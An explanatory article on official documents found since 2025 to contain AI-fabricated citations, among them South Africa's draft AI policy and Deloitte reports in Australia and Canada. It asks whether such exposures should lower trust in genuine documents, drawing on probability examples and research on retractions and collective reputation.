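# Does exposing AI-fabricated content in official documents reduce trust in genuine ones?

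## What has been exposed in official documents since 2025

In April 2026 South Africa's government withdrew its draft national policy on artificial intelligence (AI) because some of the sources it cited did not exist. The Cabinet had approved the draft, and the government had published it on 10 April for two months of public comment. The evidence came from News24's *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026), whose reporters checked all 67 references and found that at least six were invented. Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, withdrew the draft on 26 April. He called unchecked AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation", according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).

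The South African draft is one of several documents issued since 2025 by ministries, a police force, an EU agency and government consultants that contain nonexistent sources, quotations or events. In most cases, an AI system apparently invented them and nobody checked. Here, "fabricated content" means material of this kind, and "exposure" means the public revelation that a document contains it. "Official documents" are any that a public body issues or commissions, including policy papers, consultants' reports, court rulings, prosecutors' filings and police reports. Most people who rely on such documents never check the footnotes and assume that somebody else has.

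Exposing AI-fabricated content plainly damages the credibility of the document concerned. It is much less clear whether the exposure also makes people doubt sound documents, such as the next paper from the same ministry or a health agency's report in another country. A related worry is that a person embarrassed by a genuine document could now dismiss it as an AI fake. The benefit of doing so is called the liar's dividend.

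### How an invented citation gets into a document

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly calculating which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, given all the text so far. References follow a regular pattern of surname, initial, year, title made of the topic's usual words, journal, volume and page range. A model trained on huge numbers of real references can fill each slot with something likely, but the calculation doesn't include checking whether the resulting reference exists. AI researchers call such inventions hallucinations. Connecting a model to a search tool or a library database helps, but somebody still has to open the source and check that it supports the sentence.

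The South African list contained two kinds of fake references. One entry cited volume 2, issue 3, pages 143 to 156 of the *AI Policy Journal*, but News24 could find no evidence that such a journal exists. Another cited a 2022 article on legal frameworks for AI in the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, which does exist. Its managing editor said that the journal had never published the article, or anyone with the first author's surname. Fake references to real journals are harder to catch, because a reader who recognises the journal has less reason to check further.

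How often AI fabricates references depends on the model and the task. Researchers had GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, write six literature reviews on mental-health disorders. They could not match nearly a fifth of the 176 references to any real work, and 45% of the references to real publications contained errors. Newer models with search tools can do better, but several of the documents below date from when offices were using GPT-4o or older models.

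The consulting firm Deloitte has given the most exact account of how AI-fabricated content gets into official documents. In 2025, staff at its Australian arm were finishing a report for the government and used two AI tools, ChatGPT and an in-house system running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, for what the firm called publishing tasks. In a letter that Australia's Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte explained that the team had pasted in its source list and draft citations and asked the tools to complete and format them to match a style guide. A language model asked to complete a citation will fill in missing details even when it lacks the correct information. Staff then reviewed the output, correcting some errors but missing others.

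So the fabrications can enter at the end, after people have done the research and written the text. Similarly, two South African officials acknowledged after their suspension that they had used ChatGPT while editing the draft policy and had told nobody, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, also pointed to a Chilean government document that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. She called it the source of the references but, when pressed by a committee chair, would not confirm that the fictitious ones had come from it.

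A 2025 education plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador cited a 2008 National Film Board film, *Schoolyard Games*, that does not exist. According to Plagiarism Today's *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (2025), the University of Victoria had invented the film for a style guide to show students how to format a citation. The minister in charge denied that a language model was responsible. If one was, it probably reproduced the citation because sample references look exactly like real ones in training data.

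### Trust in what?

Trust is the willingness to believe or rely on a document or an institution. Researchers measure it by asking people or watching what they do. After an exposure, trust in different documents and institutions can change separately. In the South African case, these are the draft AI policy, the communications department that issued it, the department's other papers, and papers from other institutions, such as the statistics office or a foreign ministry of health.

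The draft policy had a real fault, so it is reasonable for people to lose faith in it and to think less of the department. Spillover is a change in trust in people, documents or institutions that were not at fault. Here, that would mean a change in trust in the department's sound papers or in those of other institutions. A survey of how far people trust "the government" is therefore weak evidence of whether they would believe the government's next report, and no evidence of whether they would believe another country's.

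When a consulting firm writes a report and a department publishes it, readers may blame either or both for its faults, and the firm has other clients. Deloitte's member firms in Australia and Canada are separate legal entities with no liability for each other's work, but Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, presented a faulty Canadian report as the second time in a year that the firm had been criticized. The legal structure can also leave nobody accountable for the fault. Brake (2026) reported that the accounting body in Newfoundland and Labrador cannot investigate the Deloitte entity that wrote the report there.

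It also matters whether a scandal improves readers' discernment, meaning their ability to tell true material from false, or increases their general scepticism, meaning they believe less of both. Suppose a reader believes 80% of the genuine documents she sees and 40% of the fabricated ones. If a scandal teaches her to check footnotes and the figures become 80% and 20%, her discernment has improved. If they become 60% and 20%, the gap is still 40 points, so she has only become more sceptical, and she now rejects twice as many genuine documents. A researcher who tested her only with fabricated documents would see the same improvement in both cases.

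### The main cases

The first exposure to draw wide attention involved the "Make Our Children Healthy Again" assessment, a report on the causes of chronic disease in children that a White House commission published in May 2025. The news outlet NOTUS found that seven of its more than 500 sources did not appear to exist. The White House press secretary cited "formatting issues", and the government replaced the file. The evidence of AI use comes from The Washington Post, which found footnotes containing a code characteristic of citations from OpenAI's software, as Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* noted.

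Australia's case is the best documented, because two departments released the correspondence. The employment department had hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. In August 2025 a journalist from the Australian Financial Review sent the department a list of suspect references supplied by an academic who studies welfare. The list appears in emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). Two entries were books attributed to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists, although she had written blog posts with similar titles. A third was a law journal article that also appeared not to exist. A fourth was a real article cited under the wrong title. Deloitte had used it to support a principle of software design, but the article argues against excessive conditions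 on welfare.

The corrected version of Deloitte's report removed a dozen references to two nonexistent works attributed to Crawford and two references to a nonexistent report attributed to a Swedish professor, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025). CFO Dive reported that the original also contained a made-up quotation attributed to a Federal Court judgment. Deloitte insisted throughout that its findings and recommendations stood.

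Journalists found fabricated citations in two official documents in Newfoundland and Labrador within about ten weeks. The province's education plan, the Education Accord, came out in August 2025 after 18 months of work. In September the public broadcaster CBC reported that it contained at least 15 citations to articles and documents that do not exist (summarised in Price, 2025, *Canada*). In November a local news site, The Independent, examined a 526-page plan for staffing the health service, for which the province had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million. It found citations to papers that do not exist and real researchers credited with work they had no part in. One of them, the nursing professor Gail Tomblin Murphy, said she had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors.

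Outside researchers found AI-generated or otherwise faulty references in the 2025 reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published on threats to European networks. By one count, 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were wrong. The agency issued a revised version that corrected some of the links, according to Tech Policy Press.

South Africa's second case came within about a week of the first. Legalbrief's *Home Affairs to suspend officials over AI hallucinations* reports that News24 found fictitious academic titles, links to nonexistent pages and real titles credited to the wrong authors in a white paper on citizenship and immigration that the Cabinet had just approved. Because the text never cited the entries, the home affairs department concluded that someone had generated the reference list after the paper was written and attached it. The department withdrew the list but kept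 the policy.

In June 2026 the US federal health department rewrote the terms of its teen pregnancy prevention grants to require every grantee to teach "body literacy", and gave seven citations in support. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the organisations challenging the terms, checked them all. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that two of the articles did not exist, and that three citations named real authors but credited their work to journals that had never published it. Talmor also found the articles the department might have meant, and they did not support its claims. One, cited on adolescents' decisions, was about infection rates in adults with several partners. On 19 August Judge Christopher Cooper called citations like these "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

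Fabricated content can go beyond footnotes, as British cases show. A local safety group barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham in November 2025 after West Midlands Police advised that they were a risk. The force's supporting report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told MPs that the force did not use AI. In January 2026 he wrote to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee that the match had come from Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, and he retired within days. In November 2026 the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, was also exposed over a legal precedent that does not exist.

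| Document | What was false | Who found it | How the issuer responded | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US "Make Our Children Healthy Again" assessment, May 2025 | Studies that do not exist; others misattributed | NOTUS, a news outlet | Spoke of formatting issues; replaced the file | Inferred from codes in the footnotes |
| Deloitte's welfare system review, Australia, July 2025 | Books, articles, a court quotation | A welfare academic, through a newspaper | Corrected report, apology, part refund | Admitted, for citations and one case summary |
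| Newfoundland and Labrador health staffing plan, May 2025 | Papers and co-authorships | The Independent, a news site | Province asked Deloitte to check; firm corrected citations | Admitted, for a few citations |
| Newfoundland and Labrador Education Accord, August 2025 | At least 15 sources, one of them a film | CBC | Took the report offline; hired outside checkers | Disputed; minister denied it |
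| ENISA threat report, 2025 | 26 of 492 footnotes faulty | Outside researchers | Revised version | Inferred |
| West Midlands Police report, 2025 | A football match | MPs questioned it | Apology; chief constable retired | Denied, then admitted |
| South Africa's draft AI policy, April 2026 | At least 6 of 67 references | News24 | Withdrew the draft; suspended two officials | Inferred, then admitted |
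| South Africa's immigration white paper, 2026 | Titles, links, authors | News24 | Withdrew the reference list only; suspended two officials | Inferred by the department itself |
| US teen pregnancy grant notices, June 2026 | 5 of 7 citations faulty | Opposing lawyer | Case still open in September 2026 | Inferred by the judge |

In every case in the table, somebody outside the issuing body raised the problem. Malatsi conceded to Parliament that internal checks had flagged nothing before News24 published, as Dludla reported from the hearing. Australia's finance department also learned of Deloitte's errors from the press. One exception, not in the table, is the University of Hawaii's economic research organisation, UHERO, which withdrew a report in July 2026 after the report's own author found the error. Readers of that withdrawal learned both that there had been a mistake and that somebody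 at UHERO checks, while the South African public learned only of the mistake.

### How much the issuers conceded

Nearly all of these bodies first said that the references were wrong but the substance was sound. South Africa's communications department told News24 that it was looking into "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the policy. Malatsi abandoned that defence almost at once. When he withdrew the draft, he said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the document's integrity. A month later, he told MPs that AI had invented "up to a maximum of six" references, according to iAfrica. News24 had reported at least six and said it could not establish the full number.

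Bernard Davis, Newfoundland and Labrador's education minister at the time, maintained this defence for longer. He pointed out that only 15 of about 450 sources, roughly 3%, were false, and said that this did not affect the report's credibility. Asked about AI, he told reporters "Absolutely not" (VOCM, 2025). The report's two lead authors, both education professors, said that the errors must have been introduced after they gave the text to the government (The Independent, *PCs ‘not prioritizing’ review of AI policies following Education Accord scandal*). The Progressive Conservatives, who took office that autumn, also suggested that the errors began inside government. The province hired an editing firm to review every reference in the C$755,000 report (The Independent, *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government*).

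A percentage like Davis's is a poor guide to the damage, which depends largely on what relies on the false sources, and this varies widely between cases. The South African white paper has the strongest defence, because a list that the text never cites cannot have shaped the text. Deloitte's defence in Australia is also fairly good. Its review mostly analysed computer code and found serious defects in the welfare system, and the Commonwealth ombudsman separately found that hundreds of payment suspensions were unlawful. None of those findings depend on the invented books attributed to Professor Crawford. However, the report also misdescribed a court case about welfare debts and cited a scholar's article for something it does not argue.

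The Newfoundland and Labrador health plan is in a weaker position. Paoli relayed The Independent's finding that Deloitte had based conclusions about cost-effectiveness on papers that do not exist. Deloitte Canada said it stood by its recommendations and had used AI only "to support a small number of research citations". Global News reported in *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations* that the province's health department asked the firm to check its own work.

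The defence hardly works for the American grant notices. The law reserves three quarters of the programme's money for projects that copy approaches "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". The health department wanted body literacy in those projects, though it conceded in the notice that standards for teaching it were nearly absent across the country. The footnotes were meant to supply the evidence the law required, and most of them failed to do so. Crosscheck overstates slightly in writing that five of the seven "were not real", since three had real authors and recognisable originals, but this correction helps the department little because the originals do not support its claims.

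In the Australian case, a reader who rejected Deloitte's whole review because of its faulty references would also reject a true account of a system that penalised people on welfare. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, wrote to Deloitte in September 2025 that the errors risked undermining the "substance and credibility" of the analysis and harming the reputation of both organisations.

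Rishniw also complained about disclosure. Deloitte had told the finance department that it had informed her department of the nature and cause of the errors. She replied that the firm had apologised for badly transcribed references but had never mentioned generative AI as the cause, and she asked it to correct the statement in writing. Her department had agreed to the use of a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing computer code, but the agreement did not cover citations. Deloitte (2025) apologised on 14 October for a report below its own standards and for a failure of review, in a letter that does not mention AI. In South Africa, Malatsi similarly thought that the failure to disclose the use of ChatGPT, more than the use itself, had turned a drafting mistake into a credibility problem, Moonstone reported.

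Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its Australian contract, which was worth about A$440,000. Rishniw's letter puts the repayment at A$97,587.11 including tax, and Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) gives the same sum, from a Senate hearing. That is about 22% of the fee, or roughly US$63,000. Some outlets mistakenly give the value of the whole contract as the refund. The US$290,000 in American coverage is that full value in US dollars.

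### What happened to trust

No published survey appears to have measured public trust before and after any of these exposures. Johan Fourie, an economic historian who helped News24 check the South African references, said that doubts would now spread from the error to the whole document. Malatsi told MPs that the false references had put a "very major question mark" over the draft's credibility. In Canada, a public administration specialist at Carleton University said that public trust in government was at stake (Medicine Hat News, 2025). They may well be right, but none of them offered a measurement, and Fourie and Malatsi were talking about the exposed document, where a loss of trust is least surprising.

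The governments' own conduct is slightly better evidence, since officials acted on their doubts and spent money doing so. One bad reference list led South Africa's home affairs department to hire a law firm to review every policy document it had produced in more than three years. The review goes back to 30 November 2022, which the department considers the date the first large language model became available to the public. The department announced the review in *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use*. Australia's finance department began checking the quality of Deloitte's work for the rest of the public service. Newfoundland and Labrador went further and now requires every bidder for government work, not just Deloitte, to declare any planned use of AI, according to CFJC Today's *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026).

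An official who orders these checks may still believe the documents and simply want to be able to vouch for them. Officials would also be blamed for a second failure, so they have a reason for caution that the public lacks.

South Africa's draft might have offered a rough test of public reaction, because people were commenting on it when the news broke, but its withdrawal ended the consultation after 16 days. In May officials aimed to publish a new version for comment in January 2027. By September Malatsi was promising to put one before the Cabinet by the end of the financial year in March, according to Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*. Any survey that starts when the new version appears will lack a baseline from before the exposure.

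## How one exposed fake should change belief in other documents

A reader who learns that a ministry cited invented sources has good reason to trust its other reports a little less. How much less depends partly on how many reports somebody checked before finding the faulty one, which news stories seldom mention. Simple probability can show what a reasonable reader would conclude, which helps distinguish justified caution from overreaction. The two examples below use made-up numbers.

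### The number of documents checked

Suppose a reader thinks that about 1% of a ministry's documents contain fabricated content, but isn't sure of the figure. Statisticians often describe an uncertain belief about a rate with a Beta distribution. Beta(1, 99) means the reader is as confident as if she had already seen one faulty document and 99 sound ones, so her average estimate is 1%. Each further faulty document she sees adds one to the first number, and each sound document adds one to the second.

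A newspaper then reports a fake. If its reporters checked only that document, the counts become 2 and 99, and her estimate should roughly double from 1% to 2/101, or about 2%. If they checked 200 documents and found one fake, the counts become 2 and 298, and her estimate should fall by a third to 2/300, or about 0.7%. If they checked 100 documents and found one fake, which is the rate she expected, her estimate should stay at 1%.

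Her confidence in her initial estimate matters too. Someone else might also start at 1% but know very little about the ministry, a belief described by Beta(0.1, 9.9). Finding one fake in the only document checked should raise his estimate to 10%. For someone with long experience of the ministry, say Beta(10, 990), the same news should raise it only to 1.1%. A researcher who finds that trust fell sharply after an exposure therefore can't conclude from the size of the fall that people overreacted, because they may have known little about the institution beforehand.

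Some of the missing numbers are available for scientific papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. In the first seven weeks of 2026, about one paper in 277 cited a paper that does not exist, up from one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the same audit found 4,046 likely fakes among 97.1 million verified references, or about one in 24,000. This rate per reference is the better guide when checking a single footnote, but the rate per paper is more useful for judging whether a whole paper is sound.

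Rates also differ between fields. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an audit of 17,842 papers from three computational linguistics conferences. The share of papers with fabricated references rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, about twelve times the biomedical rate for that year.

The only figure available for courts is a count of more than 1,000 filings with hallucinated citations, which Liu, Stammbach and Henderson give in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* Calculating a rate would require knowing how many filings people examined. No comparable audit of official documents appears to exist, although South Africa's home affairs department could supply a small one by publishing how many documents pass its lawyers' review.

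### What survives checking

The second example concerns documents that nobody has exposed. Let f be the share of documents that contain fabrications, and d the chance that somebody catches a fabrication when there is one. The probability that an unexposed document is genuine is then

(1 − f) / (1 − f + f(1 − d)).

The numerator is the share of documents that are genuine. The denominator is that share plus the share that are fabricated but undetected. The table shows this calculation for 1,000 documents.

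| f | d | Exposed | Missed | Chance that an unexposed document is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 10 | 40 | 96.0% |
| 5% | 80% | 40 | 10 | 99.0% |
| 10% | 80% | 80 | 20 | 97.8% |
| 40% | 20% | 80 | 320 | 65.2% |

A rise in exposed fakes can justify more trust in the remaining documents if it comes from better checking. When checkers raise their catch rate from 20% to 80% and the share of documents that are fabricated stays the same, exposures quadruple and the remaining documents become more reliable. The remaining documents can become more reliable even if fabrication becomes more common. If the fabricated share doubles from 5% to 10% while the catch rate rises from 20% to 80%, the public hears of eight times as many fakes, yet an unexposed document is more likely to be genuine.

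Newspaper readers see only the exposures. Eighty exposures could mean that checkers are catching most of a modest number of faulty documents or missing most of a huge number, in which case about a third of the unexposed documents would be faulty. Readers can better interpret the count if they know whether anyone has started looking harder and whether the issuer found the fault itself, as happened at the University of Hawaii.

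Unexposed documents do not all deserve the same trust. The formula gives an average across both documents that someone examined and passed and documents that nobody opened. For a document that nobody has opened, the chance of being genuine is still 1 − f, however well the checkers do on other documents.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) put the rate of fabricated references in survey papers about AI at 17%. Its authors later checked the source files of 50 surveys and found a rate of about 0.14%. The original figure came from errors in extracting and classifying citations. When fabrication is rare, even a fairly good detector can cast suspicion on many genuine documents. Suppose f is 5%, and checkers catch 80% of the bad documents but wrongly flag 5% of the genuine ones. Out of 1,000 documents, they would flag 40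 bad ones and about 48 genuine ones, so more than half of the flagged documents would be genuine.

### When doubt should spread to other documents

A ministry's documents have different authors, contractors, tools and checkers, which both examples leave out. A fake in one document is evidence about another only if the same cause could have affected both.

An exposed fake most clearly casts doubt on other documents by the same author. In March 2026 Rudy Renfer, a federal prosecutor in North Carolina, came under scrutiny for a brief with fabricated quotations. He reportedly admitted that he had used AI to help draft it after losing an earlier version. The court then found similar quotations in other filings he had signed, according to the AI Incident Database. Anyone who doubted Renfer's other filings after the first discovery would have been right, but the case is much weaker evidence about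 his colleagues' work.

Passing the same checks as an exposed fake is nearly as good a reason to doubt a document. South Africa's draft AI policy and immigration white paper came from different departments, but Cabinet approved both. Evidently nobody had opened the sources at any stage. It would be reasonable to question the reference list of a third policy that had gone through the same process.

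How much one faulty report from a contractor should lower trust in its other reports depends on what its offices have in common. Deloitte's Australian and Canadian firms are legally separate, so a faulty report from one is evidence about the other's work only if they share methods, software or standards of review. Two faulty reports in a year might point to something shared. But Deloitte's firms write many reports, and it is hard to judge how bad two faulty ones are without knowing how many have been checked.

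If one office's document contains AI fabrications, the fact that another office also uses AI is by itself weak evidence that its documents do too, because models and habits differ so much. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites older results in which the share of invented citations in a medical task ranged from 28.6% for GPT-4 to 91.4% for Google's Bard. Learning that both offices had pasted in output from the same model without opening the sources would be much stronger evidence.

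Readers rarely know these details, so they rely on the reputation of the group. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, the economist Jean Tirole (1996) explained why this can be rational. He modelled a group's reputation as the sum of its members' reputations. Outsiders see each member's record only imperfectly, so they judge members partly by the group's past behaviour. If outsiders could see individual behaviour perfectly, the group's reputation would play no role (Tirole, 1993, a working paper of the same title).

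In Tirole's model, employers meet workers who are always honest, always dishonest, or dishonest only when they gain from it. An employer can offer an efficient task, in which cheating would do more harm, or a less productive but safer one. She may learn that a worker has cheated before, but otherwise has to judge him by his group. Tirole found that a single burst of corruption can do permanent damage. Workers with tainted records have less to gain from honesty, and employers can't tell newcomers apart from them. The newcomers therefore face the same suspicion, also have too little to gain from honesty, and start to cheat. A brief crackdown does not end this cycle, although Tirole cautioned that he had shown this only for an example.

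The working paper also discusses car buyers, who don't know which worker built their car and so can only punish the brand, while the manufacturer can dismiss the worker. Similarly, readers of a policy paper don't know who compiled its reference list, but the ministry can find out, and South Africa's departments suspended officials. If readers discounted all of a department's papers regardless of quality, its careful officials would gain little from checking their sources, much like Tirole's newcomers. But anybody can look up a citation, whereas a worker's past is mostly hidden. Once an independent person has checked a document's references, the department's reputation should matter much less to whether readers believe them.

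Volkswagen's emissions scandal shows how much one organisation's deception can harm others. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that lowered their emissions during official tests. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) compared changes in sales across manufacturers and modelled what buyers would pay. They estimated that the scandal lowered the value buyers placed on other German carmakers' vehicles by an average of $2,057 and cut those carmakers' annual sales by 34.6%.

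Some of the suspicion turned out to be justified, even though the other companies had no part in Volkswagen's fraud. Regulators tested other cars after the scandal and found undisclosed emissions software in Mercedes-Benz diesels. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The U.S. Reaches $1.5 Billion Settlement with Daimler AG Over Emissions Cheating* describes allegations covering more than 250,000 vans and cars sold between 2009 and 2016. Buyers in 2015 couldn't have known this, but they had much more reason to suspect other diesels that had to pass the same tests than to suspect a car for being German.

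The 34.6% fall in sales is probably a poor guide to how far belief in official documents would fall. Buyers who trust BMW slightly less can choose a Lexus, so a carmaker can lose many sales after a small loss of trust. Citizens have only one tax authority, and may keep following its guidance even if they trust it slightly less. The comparison is also weak because Volkswagen cheated deliberately, while most of the officials and consultants exposed since 2025 seem to have been careless.

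### Why unchecked citations persuade

Citations used to be decent evidence that a document was sound, even for readers who never looked them up. Inventing a convincing one took some effort, and any reader could expose it, so authors had little to gain from faking them. Readers could reasonably rely on the few who did check. A language model can now produce a page of plausible references in seconds, often faster than an honest author can find real ones. Sound and unsound documents can therefore look equally well sourced, and when they do, readers can infer very little from the presence of references.

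People trust AI search answers slightly more when they include reference links, and one bad link may make little difference. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI answers to nine searches, on subjects from gun control to vaccines. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a seven-point trust score. Adding links raised trust by 0.091 points, a small but statistically significant increase. For seven of the searches, the researchers also tested versions with one broken or irrelevant link. These scored only 0.021 points lower than the versions with valid links, a difference that could easily be chance.

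The result is more striking because Li and Aral had warned participants at the start that they might see fictitious information. Participants did respond to other cues, rating answers 0.213 points lower when told in a note that few users had found them helpful than when told that most had. So they were paying attention to what was on the screen, but apparently not to where the links led. But each altered answer had only one bad link, and a reader who clicked on a different one would have found nothing wrong.

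Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), three of whom worked at Deloitte, tested much worse citations in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. Each of the 303 participants asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five, either relevant to the answer or taken at random from other people's questions. Compared with no citations, relevant citations raised trust by 0.394 points. Random ones raised it by about 0.13 points, 0.268 less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

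Participants checked the citations on only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had any. Checking meant only hovering over a citation number to see the web address. When participants checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. The analysis overstates the precision of the small gain in trust from random citations, because it treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people.

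Neither experiment found that a bad citation damaged trust in later answers. In Ding and colleagues' study, trust did not drop noticeably after a participant had checked a random citation. In Li and Aral's, people whose first answer contained an invalid link trusted later answers about as much as everyone else, though most of them probably never noticed it. An exposure in the news is different because a journalist has checked the reference and published the result. These studies can explain why readers miss fabricated references, but they can't show how readers react once they find out.

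After a fake is exposed, readers should give less weight to references that nobody has opened, and roughly the same weight as before to those that somebody independent has checked. If people lower their trust in both equally, they have become more sceptical in general but no better at telling reliable references from unreliable ones.

### What the calculations leave out

How much one fake should reduce trust in other documents depends on the motive behind it, not only on the number of fakes found. If an official pasted in a reference list without reading it, the department's checks are weak, and readers have reason to doubt its other footnotes. An official who invented evidence to win an argument was dishonest, so readers have reason to doubt claims without footnotes too. A false denial after the exposure can have a similar effect.

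Partisanship affects both how much fabrication readers expect and how they interpret a report of it. Someone who dislikes the government may already expect more fabrication and may more readily believe the newspaper that reports it, while supporters may suspect the newspaper instead. The same story can therefore move the two groups further apart, even if both update their beliefs correctly from their own assumptions. Politics also seems to influence how much references affect trust. In Li and Aral's experiment, references raised trust more among Democrats than among Republicans.

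The biggest omission may be selective reporting. Reporters seldom write about a government report whose sources all turn out to exist, so the public hears about the fakes and almost never about the clean documents. Suppose the reader who started with Beta(1, 99) reads five stories about fakes from the same ministry over a few years. If she counts only those five documents, her estimate rises to 6/105, or 5.7%. If reporters had checked 1,000 documents to find the five, her estimate should have fallen to 6/1,100, or about 0.5%.

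## What retractions cost researchers who did nothing wrong

A scientific journal retracts a paper, withdrawing it from the record, when its findings turn out to be unreliable or its authors broke the rules. Researchers can measure the spillover from retractions unusually precisely because scientists cite the papers they rely on. If a retraction makes scientists wary of sound papers by the same people or on the same subject, those papers should receive fewer citations than similar papers elsewhere. Researchers also have many retractions to study. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, counted 13,210 papers that journals retracted in 2023, more than in any earlier year.

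### Other people's papers on the same subject

In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) studied 1,104 biomedical papers that journals had retracted by 2009, to see what happened to other people's papers on the same narrow subject. They found the related papers through the "related articles" feature of PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of medical research. It matches papers by subject keywords that the library's indexers assign, so authors can't influence the match. The researchers dropped every paper that shared an author with the retracted one and kept only those published before the retraction, so the retraction could not have changed their contents. That left about 60,000 related papers.

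Citations rise and fall as a paper ages, so the researchers compared each related paper with those printed immediately before and after it in the same journal issue, about 110,000 comparison papers in all. Before the retractions, citations to the two groups followed similar trends. Afterwards, the related papers received 5.7% fewer citations a year than expected from the comparison papers. The gap widened over the following years and showed no sign of closing.

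The loss per related paper was small compared with that of the retracted papers, which lost 69% of their citations. But each retraction affected about 60 related papers. The researchers estimated that the average field lost 75 citations in total, about as many as one of its better-known papers would receive.

Most of the loss fell on papers closest in subject and less than about four years old. Related papers that had cited the retracted one lost 14.8%, while those it had cited gained 6.1%. Apparently, some scientists who stayed in the field went back to earlier work that was still sound.

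### Fraud, negligence and honest mistakes

The effect on related papers depended heavily on the reason for the retraction. Azoulay and colleagues used retraction notices and other public information to judge whether the findings were still reliable and whether the authors had meant to deceive. In 202 cases the findings still stood, and the retraction was usually for plagiarism or publishing the same paper twice. Related papers lost no citations after these retractions. Their citations fell by 8.7% when the findings were in doubt and by 6.2% when the findings were clearly unusable, a difference that is not statistically significant.

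Among the 589 papers with unusable findings, deliberate deception cut citations to related papers by 7.8%. Honest mistakes, such as contaminated samples and coding errors, did not reduce them on average.

The researchers also had a category for uncertain intent, which covered negligence and unsupported claims that raised questions about the authors' motives. Their estimates imply a fall of about 8% after these retractions, similar to the fall after fraud. But the category contained only about 48 papers, and the difference between its estimate and the one for honest mistakes could be due to chance. Unfortunately, this is the category closest to an official pasting in AI-generated references without opening them.

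Retractions for unusable findings also seem to have discouraged new research. Compared with similar fields, new papers fell by about 27%. Funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, fell by about 74%. The funding figure probably exaggerates the damage, because the researchers counted a grant only if it led to a paper in the field within three years, so a fall in papers also reduced the funding they measured. The fields were also tiny, averaging about four new papers a year.

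### Doubting a field or avoiding it

Scientists might cite related papers less because they have learned that the field is unsound. In the early 2000s, for example, physicists discovered that Jan Hendrik Schön of Bell Labs had fabricated his results on transistors made from organic materials. Later work suggested that his materials could never have done what he claimed, so researchers had good reason to abandon that line of research.

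Alternatively, scientists may still believe the related papers but worry that colleagues will think less of them for working in a disgraced field. Woo-Suk Hwang, a South Korean scientist, falsely claimed to have obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. After he was exposed, other researchers avoided his line of work for several years. A Harvard team then showed that some of his lesser claims contained useful insights.

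The two explanations have different implications for official documents. If scientists avoided citing related papers to protect their own reputations, citations could have fallen without anyone losing trust in those papers. A citizen reading a tax leaflet has no reputation to protect, although a civil servant deciding whether to quote another department's report might.

Azoulay and colleagues tried to separate the explanations in two ways. They first compared fraud with honest mistakes among findings that were equally unusable. Scientists who cared only about whether the retracted finding was true should react equally to both, yet fraud did more damage to related papers. This fits a fear of association, but scientists may also take fraud, more than a mistake, as a sign that cheating is common in the field or that honest work there leads nowhere. The researchers doubted this because the loss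 was largest in fast-growing fields (14.4%, against 3.4% in others).

They then compared citations by academics with citations by company scientists, who they assumed would care less about academic standing. Both groups cut their citations to the retracted papers by about 73%. Academics also cut their citations to related papers by 5.3%, while company scientists cut theirs by only 0.6%, which could easily be chance. Company scientists had good reason to avoid unsound research, so their continued use of the related papers suggests that most of those papers were sound. Academics reduced their citations only to related papers that no patent had cited.

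The researchers concluded that worries about status played an important part, but they could not say how large. Their comparison depends on an untested assumption about what company scientists care about. Even so, their conclusion is a good reason not to read the 5.7% fall as a 5.7% loss of trust.

### The authors' other papers

Spillover onto the authors' own earlier work was larger. *The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2015) compared 376 American medical researchers who had a paper retracted with 759 who had published in the same journal issues. It counted citations only to earlier papers outside the retracted paper's subfield, which helps separate doubts about a person from doubts about a subject. These citations fell by 10.7% on average. They fell by 8.2% after a mistake and 17.6% after misconduct.

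Many of these researchers may have done nothing wrong, since a retraction affects every co-author. Public sources clearly blamed only 24 of the 376.

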